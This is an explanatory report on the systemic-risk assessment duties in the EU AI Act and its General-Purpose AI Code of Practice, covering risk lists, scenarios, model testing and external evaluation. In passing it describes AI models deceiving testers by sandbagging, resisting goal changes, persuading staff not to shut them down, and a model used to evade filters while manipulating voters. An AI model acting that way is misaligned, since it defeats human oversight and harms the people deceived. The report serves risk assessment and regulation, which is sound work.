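# Systemic risk assessment requirements in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

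## What the AI Act requires and what the Code adds

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the large models inside those products. It places the heaviest duties on the companies behind the most capable models. These companies must assess and mitigate what the Act calls systemic risks.

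The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), published on 10 July 2025, sets out how those companies can carry out the duties. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as a voluntary tool written by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The requirements for assessing systemic risk are in the Safety and Security Chapter ("the Chapter"), which is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

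### Models, providers and the market

Under the Act, a model is the trained component of an AI product. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model becomes a system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI model shows significant generality. It can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. A program that only plays chess would not qualify, however much computing power was used to train it.

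The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. *Article 3*, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available on the EU market, and "making available" as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A company therefore places its model on the market whether it sells access or offers a free download in the course of its business.

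According to the *General FAQ*'s summary of the Commission's guidelines, the rules also cover models that a company integrates into its own AI systems. They cover models used only in internal processes too, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. Under that wording, a model that a company runs purely for its own research seems to fall outside the rules. This gap could matter a good deal, since a company may use a new model in-house well before anyone else can. The Chapter narrows the gap for models intended for the market, because its commitments begin during development.

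A company that merely adapts another's model becomes a provider itself only in exceptional cases.

### What makes a risk systemic

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties on documentation and copyright. The duties on systemic risk apply only to models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so capabilities that put a model at the frontier in 2024 may fall below it two years later.

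Article 3(65) then attaches several conditions to the term "systemic risk":

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can propagate at scale across the value chain, meaning the line of companies that build on a model and pass it along.

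If a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen and weaker models could not, that risk would plausibly meet every condition. A model that often gets train times wrong might mislead millions of people, but weaker models make the same mistake, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. Disinformation is a harder case. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, whose examples of systemic risk include disinformation at scale, lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over autonomous models. But older models can write propaganda too, so a provider has to work out what its more capable model adds.

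The Act regulates "high-risk AI systems" separately from models with systemic risk. A system is high-risk because people use it as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, or in a sensitive area, such as employment or law enforcement. The systemic-risk duties apply to a model because of what it can do, however it is used. Both sets of duties can apply to one product. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, the firm may owe the high-risk duties for the tool, while the model's developer owes the systemic-risk duties for the model.

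### The compute threshold and the Commission's power to designate

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses a proxy. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 of these operations per second, would reach the threshold in under twelve days. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold. It put the threshold for being a general-purpose model at 10^23, a hundred times lower.

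The threshold can misclassify models in either direction, and the Act provides ways to correct both errors. A provider whose model crosses the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk. This argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's autonomy and its use of tools. In its 2024 answers, the Commission concedes that a less advanced model can pose systemic risks, for example through its reach or through scaffolding,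 the software that lets a model act in many steps.

As algorithms and chips improve, a fixed amount of compute yields more capability every year. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that its model will meet it. The second alternative, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces from Article 52, can apply before training ends, because a company that has committed to a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations presumably already knows that its model will meet the condition. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission may still designate the model as one with systemic risk. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* adds that the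 Commission must publish a list of such models and keep it current.

### Four duties and little method

Once a model is in this class, Article 55(1) gives its provider four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- assess and mitigate those risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate security.

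CSET called the Act "relatively vague" on how to meet these duties, and the second one shows why. Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, but the Act doesn't specify which tests to run, how hard to push the model in them, how much risk is too much, or when a change to the model requires a new assessment. Two companies could interpret the Act in good faith and do very different amounts of work.

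The AI Office has to judge the result. It is legally a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, and the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission. National authorities supervise many AI systems, but they have no such role for general-purpose models.

The duties took effect before the powers to enforce them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for models that reach the market on or after this date |
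| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and enforce, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The four models that CSET named were all released before August 2025, so their providers have until 2027 to make them comply with the Act. A successor released that September had no grace period. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the AI Office used what it calls technical compliance dialogues during the first year and still prefers to start with them.

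The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The amended Article 113, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, still applies Chapter V, which covers these models, from 2 August 2025. WSGR Data Advisor confirms that the enforcement powers began on schedule a year later.

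### What Article 56 asks of a code

The Act leaves the method for assessing and managing systemic risks to codes of practice. Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate these codes, and to aim for them to identify the type and nature of systemic risks and, where appropriate, their sources. The codes should also set out measures and procedures for assessing and managing those risks and for documenting the work. The measures must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability.

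The Article also allowed the Commission to write common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. The Code came out ten weeks after its original deadline of 2 May but before the August date, and the Commission and the AI Board, which advises it on behalf of the member states, found it adequate. Providers that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, though adherence is not conclusive proof. A provider that does not sign has the same four duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

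### Ten commitments, one loop

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al.) divides the Chapter into ten commitments, each of which cites Article 55(1) as a legal basis. A company repeats Commitments 2 to 6 until it can justify releasing the model or decides not to release it.

The company begins by identifying the systemic risks that its model could create (Commitment 2). Every signatory must consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company also searches for risks beyond these four. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.

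The company then analyses each risk (Commitment 3). It gathers evidence from outside the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, and tests the model itself. It uses both to work out how the harm might unfold and to estimate its probability and severity. The company continues the analysis after release by monitoring what the model does in use.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, individually and together (Commitment 4). It does this by comparing its findings with criteria it has already written down, allowing a margin for error. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. This requirement was probably the largest departure from industry practice at the time. CSET reported in July 2025 that thresholds for acceptable risk appeared to be "almost universally undefined" across the industry. Under the Chapter,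 companies must define these thresholds, but each company chooses where to set them.

If the risks are not acceptable, the company has to reduce them. Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) change what the model does or who can use it. For example, the company might train it to refuse certain requests, filter its outputs, or release it first to vetted users. Security mitigations (Commitment 6) guard against theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

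After mitigating, the company returns to identification rather than only repeating the decision, because mitigations can raise new questions. Suppose a provider has decided in advance that a model able to break into well-defended networks unaided needs strong safeguards, and its new model turns out to have that ability. The provider adds a filter that blocks requests for attacks. Part of the question is now whether users can disguise their requests to get past the filter, or whether someone could steal the model and run it without the filter. Mitigations can also hide problems. Samwald and colleagues give the example of training a model on samples of bad behaviour, which may make later instances of that behaviour harder to spot. The company does not have to redo any part of its earlier assessment that still applies.

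A company must complete this full process at least once before it places the model on the market, and again when something undermines its case for release. Between full rounds, it runs lighter tests at points it sets in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute.

The other five commitments support the loop and let outsiders check it. Commitment 1 requires the company to write a Framework, a standing document that describes its processes and its criteria for acceptable risk. Commitment 7 requires it to send the AI Office a Model Report for each model, with the results and the reasons for going ahead. Commitment 8 covers who oversees and manages systemic risk, whether they have enough staff and computing power, and whether employees can raise concerns without retaliation. Article 55(1) has no separate duty of this kind, and Samwald and colleagues also rely on recital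 114. Commitment 9 requires the company to investigate and report serious incidents, which can also lead it to restart the loop.

Under Commitment 10, the company keeps detailed documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market and gives it to the AI Office on request. It publishes only summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

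## Identifying systemic risks and writing scenarios

The list of risks that a company draws up under Commitment 2 of the Chapter sets the scope of every later step. If the company leaves a risk off the list, it has no duty to test its model for that risk or to decide how much of it is acceptable, at least until new information leads the company to add the risk.

Under Measure 2.1, risks get onto the list in two ways. The four specified risks go on automatically, whatever the model. The company must also run an open-ended search for other risks, but which ones it adds depends on its own analysis.

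### The open search

Signatories start from five types of systemic risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A category like "risks to society" is too broad to test a model for, so Samwald and colleagues add examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile a first list. These include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. They also include illegal and false content, expressly covering child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent.

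The company must also use what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, along with general research and information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. It can therefore identify risks after release that nobody foresaw. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that on 17 July 2026 the AI Office discussed how information on models' real-world use and behaviour could support systemic risk assessments. The discussion took place in the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets the Code's signatories.

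The company then asks whether each risk on its first list is systemic. Appendix 1.2 of the Chapter gives three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65): specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant market impact and spread at scale. A risk presumably needs all of them, since otherwise it would not meet the legal definition. Six contributing characteristics also count in favour:

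- The risk grows with the model's capabilities, or may emerge only at the frontier.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The damage is permanent, or takes extraordinary effort, money or time to repair.
- A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Chapter doesn't specify how many of these a risk should have or how much each one counts. The first, that the risk grows with model capability, is easy to confuse with the essential requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Fraudulent emails get more convincing as models improve, so the risk from them grows with capability. But much weaker models can write them too, so on a strict reading the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. Several of the disputed cases below depend on this distinction.

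Finally, the company looks at where the risk would come from. Appendix 1.3 gives non-exhaustive lists of 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding flaws in software or planning over a long period. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as inventing facts or resisting changes to its goals. Affordances and the related factors concern the model's configuration and surroundings, such as which tools it can use, how many people have access, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. A model that can deceive people but almost never does so unprompted would pose little risk of deceiving them on its own, but a serious risk if a criminal could instruct it to.

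The company has to describe this search in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least ask why a risk is missing.

### The four specified risks

The definitions in Appendix 1.4 are broader in some places, and narrower in others, than their short names suggest:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN).** Risks from enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, develop, acquire, release, distribute or use the weapons or materials, or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve.
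- **Loss of control.** Risks that arise when people can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or switch it off. Possible origins include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification, and a model creating or improving AI systems autonomously.
- **Cyber offence.** Risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. Again this covers both lower barriers for malicious actors and greater impact, for example through automated discovery of vulnerabilities.
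- **Harmful manipulation.** Risks from enabling a "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe. The targets can be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the means can be persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. The definition gives particular attention to conversations over many turns and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

A laboratory accident can count as a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk even if nobody intended harm. A model that helps a thief guess one person's password would not count as a cyber offence risk, because the attack is neither large-scale nor sophisticated. A manipulation campaign aimed at a single central banker could qualify, because the definition of harmful manipulation covers high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations.

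A company must analyse all four of these risks, even if its model seems harmless in some of these respects, but it may conclude from the analysis that the danger is low. It must also define measurable levels of capability for each of the four. For a risk identified through the open search, it may use other criteria if such levels aren't suitable.

### From a risk to a scenario

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A risk source is a factor that might give rise to the risk, alone or together with others. A scenario describes one way the risk might materialise. For example, cyber offence is a risk, a model's skill at finding software flaws is one source of that risk, and a criminal group using that skill to shut down forty hospitals is a scenario. The same source can contribute to several risks. A model's persuasiveness can contribute to election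 interference, and also to loss of control if the model could talk an employee out of shutting it down.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that many of the listed capabilities also matter for beneficial uses, and that a model can have them without posing a systemic risk. Without this distinction, a company might treat a useful capability as a danger in itself.

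Measure 2.2 requires signatories to develop scenarios for each identified risk that are "appropriate" in number and level of detail. The measure is a single sentence and provides no template. Signatories base their risk modelling on these scenarios, and when they test the model, they must at least match the skill of the misuse actors described. If the scenarios include only unskilled actors who make little effort, signatories may therefore test the model with little skill or effort.

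Suppose a provider is about to sell access to a new model and needs a scenario for harmful manipulation. The actor could be a political consultancy that a foreign government secretly pays to influence a close national election. The consultancy has thirty employees, a few million euros and a purchased database of voters' interests and worries, but it could not train an advanced model itself.

The scenario requires the capability to persuade someone over a long conversation. The model must maintain a believable false identity for weeks, track what each voter has said and adapt its arguments. The scenario also requires a propensity to claim to be human when instructed. The affordances are those of an ordinary commercial product. The consultancy can access the model through an API, an interface that lets software send it requests, and can run thousands of conversations at once and connect them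 to messaging accounts.

The pathway starts when employees open accounts under several company names and split the work into requests that each look harmless, so that the provider's filters don't detect a campaign. The model then contacts 200,000 supporters of the leading candidate, posing as neighbours in local discussion groups. Over four weeks it persuades some of them that she secretly plans to close their hospital and that voting is pointless. If 2 per cent of the supporters stay at home as a result, she loses 4,000 votes and therefore an election she would have won by 3,000. The harm is the changed result, and probably some lasting distrust of elections once people learn of the campaign.

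Writing the scenario out this way lets the provider test each link, such as whether the model can hold a false identity for four weeks and whether the filters detect related requests from different accounts. It also shows that the consultancy's thirty people could not run the campaign without a model. Five twenty-minute conversations per voter add up to about 333,000 hours, which would take more than 2,000 people working full time for the four weeks. But an older model could supply those hours too, so the provider needs to know how much more persuasive the new one is. If the older model would have kept only 0.2 per cent of these voters at home, the candidate would have lost 400 votes and still won.

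One scenario is unlikely to be enough for this risk. A lobbyist who uses a model to mislead a single minister needs detailed knowledge of one person and doesn't need 200,000 conversations. A filter that flags unusual message volumes would therefore miss the lobbyist, even though it would catch the consultancy.

The Signatory Taskforce discussed harmful manipulation at its third meeting, on 27 March 2026. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a discussion of how companies should assess risks, including by identifying harmful manipulation scenarios and forecasting when models might reach higher capability levels. The discussion came more than eight months after the Code was published, which suggests that signatories had not yet agreed on a common way to write such scenarios. Forecasting also affects which scenarios are realistic,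 because a model may be able to sustain a manipulation campaign that its predecessor could not.

### Intimate images as a hard case

Suppose a company adds image editing to a chatbot on a large social network. Users upload photographs of women they know, ask for sexualised versions and post hundreds of thousands of the results within days. None of the specified risks fits well. Manipulation comes closest, but it concerns distorting what people believe or do, while the main victim is the person in the picture. The provider must still consider the risk in its open search, where such images are a named example. It then uses the essential characteristics to decide whether the risk stays on the list.

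Two of these conditions are easy to meet. Abuse on this scale plainly affects fundamental rights, and it could spread through other products built on the same model. The difficult condition is that the risk must be specific to frontier capabilities. It does not seem to be, because small image generators that anyone can download were able to make such pictures before the most advanced chatbots could. The new factors in this example were that the tool sat inside a social network and had no effective filter, which the Chapter would class as affordances and release decisions. The network's huge audience does not establish specificity either, because under Article 3(65) reach helps to show significant impact, which is a separate condition.

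There is a case for the other answer, since older tools often needed some skill and gave poor results. If the new model can turn one holiday photograph into a convincing video, and weaker models can't, then part of the harm does come from an advanced capability. A second argument, which seems weaker, is that Article 3(64) compares a model with other general-purpose models, so perhaps an app that only undresses people in photographs shouldn't count. But if single-purpose apps already create a risk, it is hard to call that risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

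When in doubt, Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to read the Appendix in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm and the legal definition of systemic risk. Here the harm is likely and serious, which is a reason to keep the risk on the list, but the legal definition is a reason to remove it. A provider whose model only makes the abuse more convenient could probably leave the risk out in good faith. Leaving it out would be much harder to justify if the model produced images or videos that weaker models could not. The omission would not make the images lawful, since other laws still apply to them.

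### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The drafters changed the list of mandatory risks twice before settling on four. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists the six in the first draft.

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Mandatory |
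| Second draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale, harmful manipulation; large-scale, illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Mandatory, with exclusions |
| Third draft | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On a separate, optional list |
| Final Code | The same four | An example in the open search |

In the second draft, the drafters moved automated AI research from a separate entry into the entry on loss of human oversight. The final Code lists it as one possible origin of loss of control.

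The definition of manipulation narrowed between the first draft and the final Code. Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the first draft included loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. A chatbot that gave everybody the same shallow summary of history might have qualified under that draft. The final definition would exclude that chatbot because it requires both strategic distortion and a target.

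Successive drafts first narrowed the discrimination risk and then moved it. The second draft covered only illegal, large-scale discrimination that arose from the model's own tendencies, for instance when many employers or banks use a biased model to make important decisions, and excluded deliberate misuse. That draft's mandatory list did not include intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which appeared among "additional risks for consideration", along with privacy and surveillance.

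The drafters also published their selection criteria at that stage. Besides applying the legal definition, they asked whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model's provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had shown that assessment was possible. Discrimination met these criteria in the second draft, but the drafters removed it from the mandatory list in the third, presumably because they had changed their view of the legal definition or of what other laws could do. The AI Office had meanwhile suggested that parts of the list might belong in official guidelines instead, because systemic risk must mean the same for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code.

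### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft drew immediate protest. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen, objected that the draft now left fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images to voluntary measures in an appendix. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe told Euronews (2025) that dealing with the most serious risks to fundamental rights would remain optional.

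In its detailed criticism, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), her organisation, CDT, rejects the idea that a risk must result from a model's most advanced capabilities. CDT objects that this creates a second hurdle, because once a model qualifies as posing systemic risk, each risk must also relate to what sets that model apart. CDT would instead look at the scale of a model's impact, since thousands of products may inherit the faults of one widely used model. It also points out that recital 110 mentions bias and discrimination, and that the Act's duty to report serious incidents covers breaches of fundamental rights.

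This is a plausible reading of the Act's purpose, but it is hard to square with the Act's wording. The second hurdle comes from Article 3(65), which a code of practice could hardly delete. The drafters also relied on it. In a statement accompanying the final text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call specificity to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition and say they wrote the Chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers.

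CDT's second argument is that discrimination passes even the drafters' test. It cites research on prejudice against African-American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. The finding shows that a risk can grow with capability, which is one of the contributing characteristics. It doesn't show that smaller models lack the prejudice, so it doesn't establish specificity on the strict reading. Evidence that some form of discrimination appeared only in the largest models would be stronger.

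The drafters also had a practical reason: they considered these risks "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. CDT's reply to this is its strongest argument. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company that sells a model but runs no such service doesn't have to do them. The social network in the image-editing chatbot example would probably be large enough to be covered, but a developer that sold the same model to fifty small apps would not have to assess the risk under that law.

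The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also leave a gap. A software firm that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model must manage risks to applicants' rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or through technical information. It may be unable to fix a bias in the underlying model because it can't retrain the model, and the model's developer may have no duty to look for the bias. Data protection law covers some models, but CDT notes that regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a particular model.

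Some developers made the opposite objection. Hugging Face, which hosts many openly shared models, argued in *EU AI Act* (2025) that three of the four remaining risks should not be mandatory either. It accepted cyber offence because developers can describe and measure concrete harms. It found no convincing evidence that more capable models play a major role in online misinformation, cited a study that saw no immediate biological risk from the language models of the time, and called loss of control closer to science fiction. It argued that without a scientific consensus on how to test for these risks, a large company could always produce results that looked relevant, while small open developers could not prove that they had done enough.

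These claims rest on evidence from March 2025, and models have become far more capable since. Under the Chapter's precautionary principle, signatories should also consider how models are likely to develop when they identify risks, especially where data are too poor for a complete assessment. A risk can therefore belong on the list before anyone has measured it well. Hugging Face's objection that developers could decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant is less outdated. The final Code defines harmful manipulation, but a provider still has to judge when a persuasive political campaign becomes a "strategic distortion" of beliefs.

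The final text gives fundamental rights somewhat more weight than the third draft did. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, that draft had placed non-discrimination, privacy and intimate images on its optional list. Signatories must now draw upon those examples when they search for risks, and must describe that search to the AI Office. If a risk to fundamental rights passes the essential tests, the company must analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, as it would for a biological weapons risk. But the specificity test remains, and ordinary discrimination will often fail it because weaker models discriminate too.

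On the day the Code came out, its drafters asked the Commission to confirm their reading by stating in its enforcement priorities that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Such a statement would make providers' search for systemic risks easier and bind the AI Office more closely to the narrow view that CDT opposes.

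## Evaluating the model and estimating the risk

Commitment 3 of the Chapter requires the company to find out how likely each risk on its list is and how much harm it would do. Measures 3.1 to 3.4 set out the steps the company must take before release, from gathering outside information to estimating the risk.

In practice, the company will move back and forth between these steps. As CSET points out, risk modelling should influence which tests the company runs. If the attack in a scenario depends on staying hidden in a hospital's network for a week, the company needs a test of that ability, which it may not have.

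### Information from outside the model

Measure 3.1 concerns "model-independent information", which could help assess several models. The suggested methods include literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts of trends such as compute use, expert panels, and surveys of people affected by models. The company decides how widely and deeply to search, depending on the risk.

This information covers things that no test of a model can reveal. A test may show that a model can write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but not how many gangs are active, how often their attacks fail or how much a hospital loses when its files are locked. The available figures are often poor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) collected such figures for nine types of attack and found that attackers reveal little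 beyond their successes, that victims sometimes keep quiet to protect their reputations, and that sources give widely different values for the same statistic.

### Testing the model

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. The tests must cover every relevant modality, so a provider worried about manipulation by voice can't rely on text-based tests alone.

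Samwald and colleagues list methods that vary widely in the time and effort they take. A set of questions can quickly check whether a model knows how a toxin works. A human uplift study takes longer, but it measures how much the model helps by comparing volunteers who attempt a task with the model to volunteers who attempt it without. Researchers can also train a "model organism", a model deliberately given a bad trait, to see whether their tests would detect it. Some testing must be open-ended, because a company that tests only for abilities it already has in mind will miss the others.

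Appendix 3 requires evaluations in a full assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. If a provider has its model attack a simulated hospital network, internal validity means that the result is accurate for that simulation. The test lacks internal validity if the model saw the solution during training or the provider ran too few attempts. If the model breaks in on 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 per cent. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 21 to 40 per cent.

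External validity means that the result is a guide to what the model would do outside the test. A simulated network with no security staff would probably make the model look more dangerous than it is. The provider can address this by documenting how the simulation differs from a real hospital and by testing in several environments. Reproducibility means that another team using the same data, code and settings gets consistent results. Outsiders can repeat the test, or the provider can securely give the AI Office what it needs to check the work.

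Many companies fell far short of this standard when the Code came out. CSET cited a report in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed described substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Even those tests appeared to lack validity.

### Getting the model to do its best

A provider can run a careful test and still underestimate its model, because models often perform much better with the right tools, instructions or time to work. The Chapter calls bringing out a model's full abilities "model elicitation". This elicitation must minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). Testers can give the model more computing power per task, connect it to tools, rewrite its instructions or train it further.

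Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum rules. First, testers must match the elicitation skills of the relevant misuse actors in the company's scenarios. If a criminal group could write software that lets the model retry a failed attack, a test that allows only one attempt is too weak. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of independent attempts has about a 23 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and about a 92 per cent chance in fifty. The rule is hardest to meet when the scenario involves a state's hackers, whose methods the company may not know.

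Second, the tests must match the model's expected use. If the provider plans to sell the model inside a coding product that can run commands on a computer, the model must have equivalent access during testing. If the provider knows that people use similar models in a certain kind of product, and can't rule out the same use of its own model, it must test for that use too.

The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these requirements with the practices of eight AI companies. Those practices include flexible limits on the amount of text a model can process in cyber tests, and results from five attempts per task in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Five attempts are better than one, but a determined attacker would probably make more.

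### Safeguards, staff and time

Companies must also test their safety mitigations, and the more the decision to release relies on a mitigation, the more thorough the testing must be. If a model can't plan a serious cyberattack with all its filters off, the filters need little testing for that risk. If the filters are the only thing preventing the attack, the company has to try hard to break them, for instance by disguising requests or by retraining the model to ignore its safety training. It must consider whether each mitigation works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely it is to become less effective, since a filter that stops every known trick on release day may fail a month later.

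The testers need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A team that assesses biological weapons might pair a machine-learning engineer with a microbiologist. Appendix 3.4 lists indicative qualifications, such as a relevant PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' work in the field. Equivalent experience also counts, which matters for risks such as loss of control, where few people have long careers.

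The company must give its testers enough computing power, engineering support, information and access. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. That version is important because testers who only see a model refuse a dangerous request could wrongly conclude that it is unable to fulfil it.

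The Chapter also requires companies to give testers enough time before a launch to design or adapt their evaluations, fix errors, run the tests and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Since this is an example, a company could allow less time for a familiar automated test, but ten days would be much harder to defend for a new test of a model's ability to evade human control.

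### Independent external evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, the company must have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions. One applies when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The other applies when the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, the company must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

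External evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. If they need confidential business information, they must agree to protect it. The company must give them the same kinds of access, time and resources as its own teams. It may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without their permission.

A public call and an evaluation of 20 business days each, run one after the other, would take eight working weeks before any contract negotiation. A company that starts looking two weeks before launch can't credibly claim that it searched early. The second exception is still fairly easy to use, because the company decides who is qualified and there may be very few candidates for a risk such as loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says the exception applies when companies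 can't secure evaluators "after reasonable efforts". That seems a fair summary, since the rule sets no fixed test for when a search has failed.

The meaning of "independent" is also open to argument. The evaluator must not depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. A single fee probably doesn't make an evaluator financially dependent, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would have a weaker claim to independence.

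A developer may also control what an external evaluator can publish. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chains of thought, which is close to the access that the Chapter describes. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public post. METR understood that this review was only about confidentiality, and it did not change its conclusions. Even so, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

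Under the Chapter's definition, such an evaluator could plausibly still count as independent, since the developer controlled publication and not the conclusions. That control may not matter to the AI Office if it can learn the conclusions another way, but the public has no other way to learn them.

### Tracing the path to harm

Test results alone are not enough to estimate risk. If a model solved 60 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, a hospital manager still wouldn't know whether to expect one more attack a year or a hundred. Under Measure 3.3, the company must model the ways the risk could materialise, using its scenarios and the evidence it has gathered.

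Engineers in other dangerous industries have long used diagrams to model risk. A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards to every combination of causes. An event tree starts with one event, such as a failed valve, and traces its possible consequences. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to AI and cites the Code as one reason for doing so.

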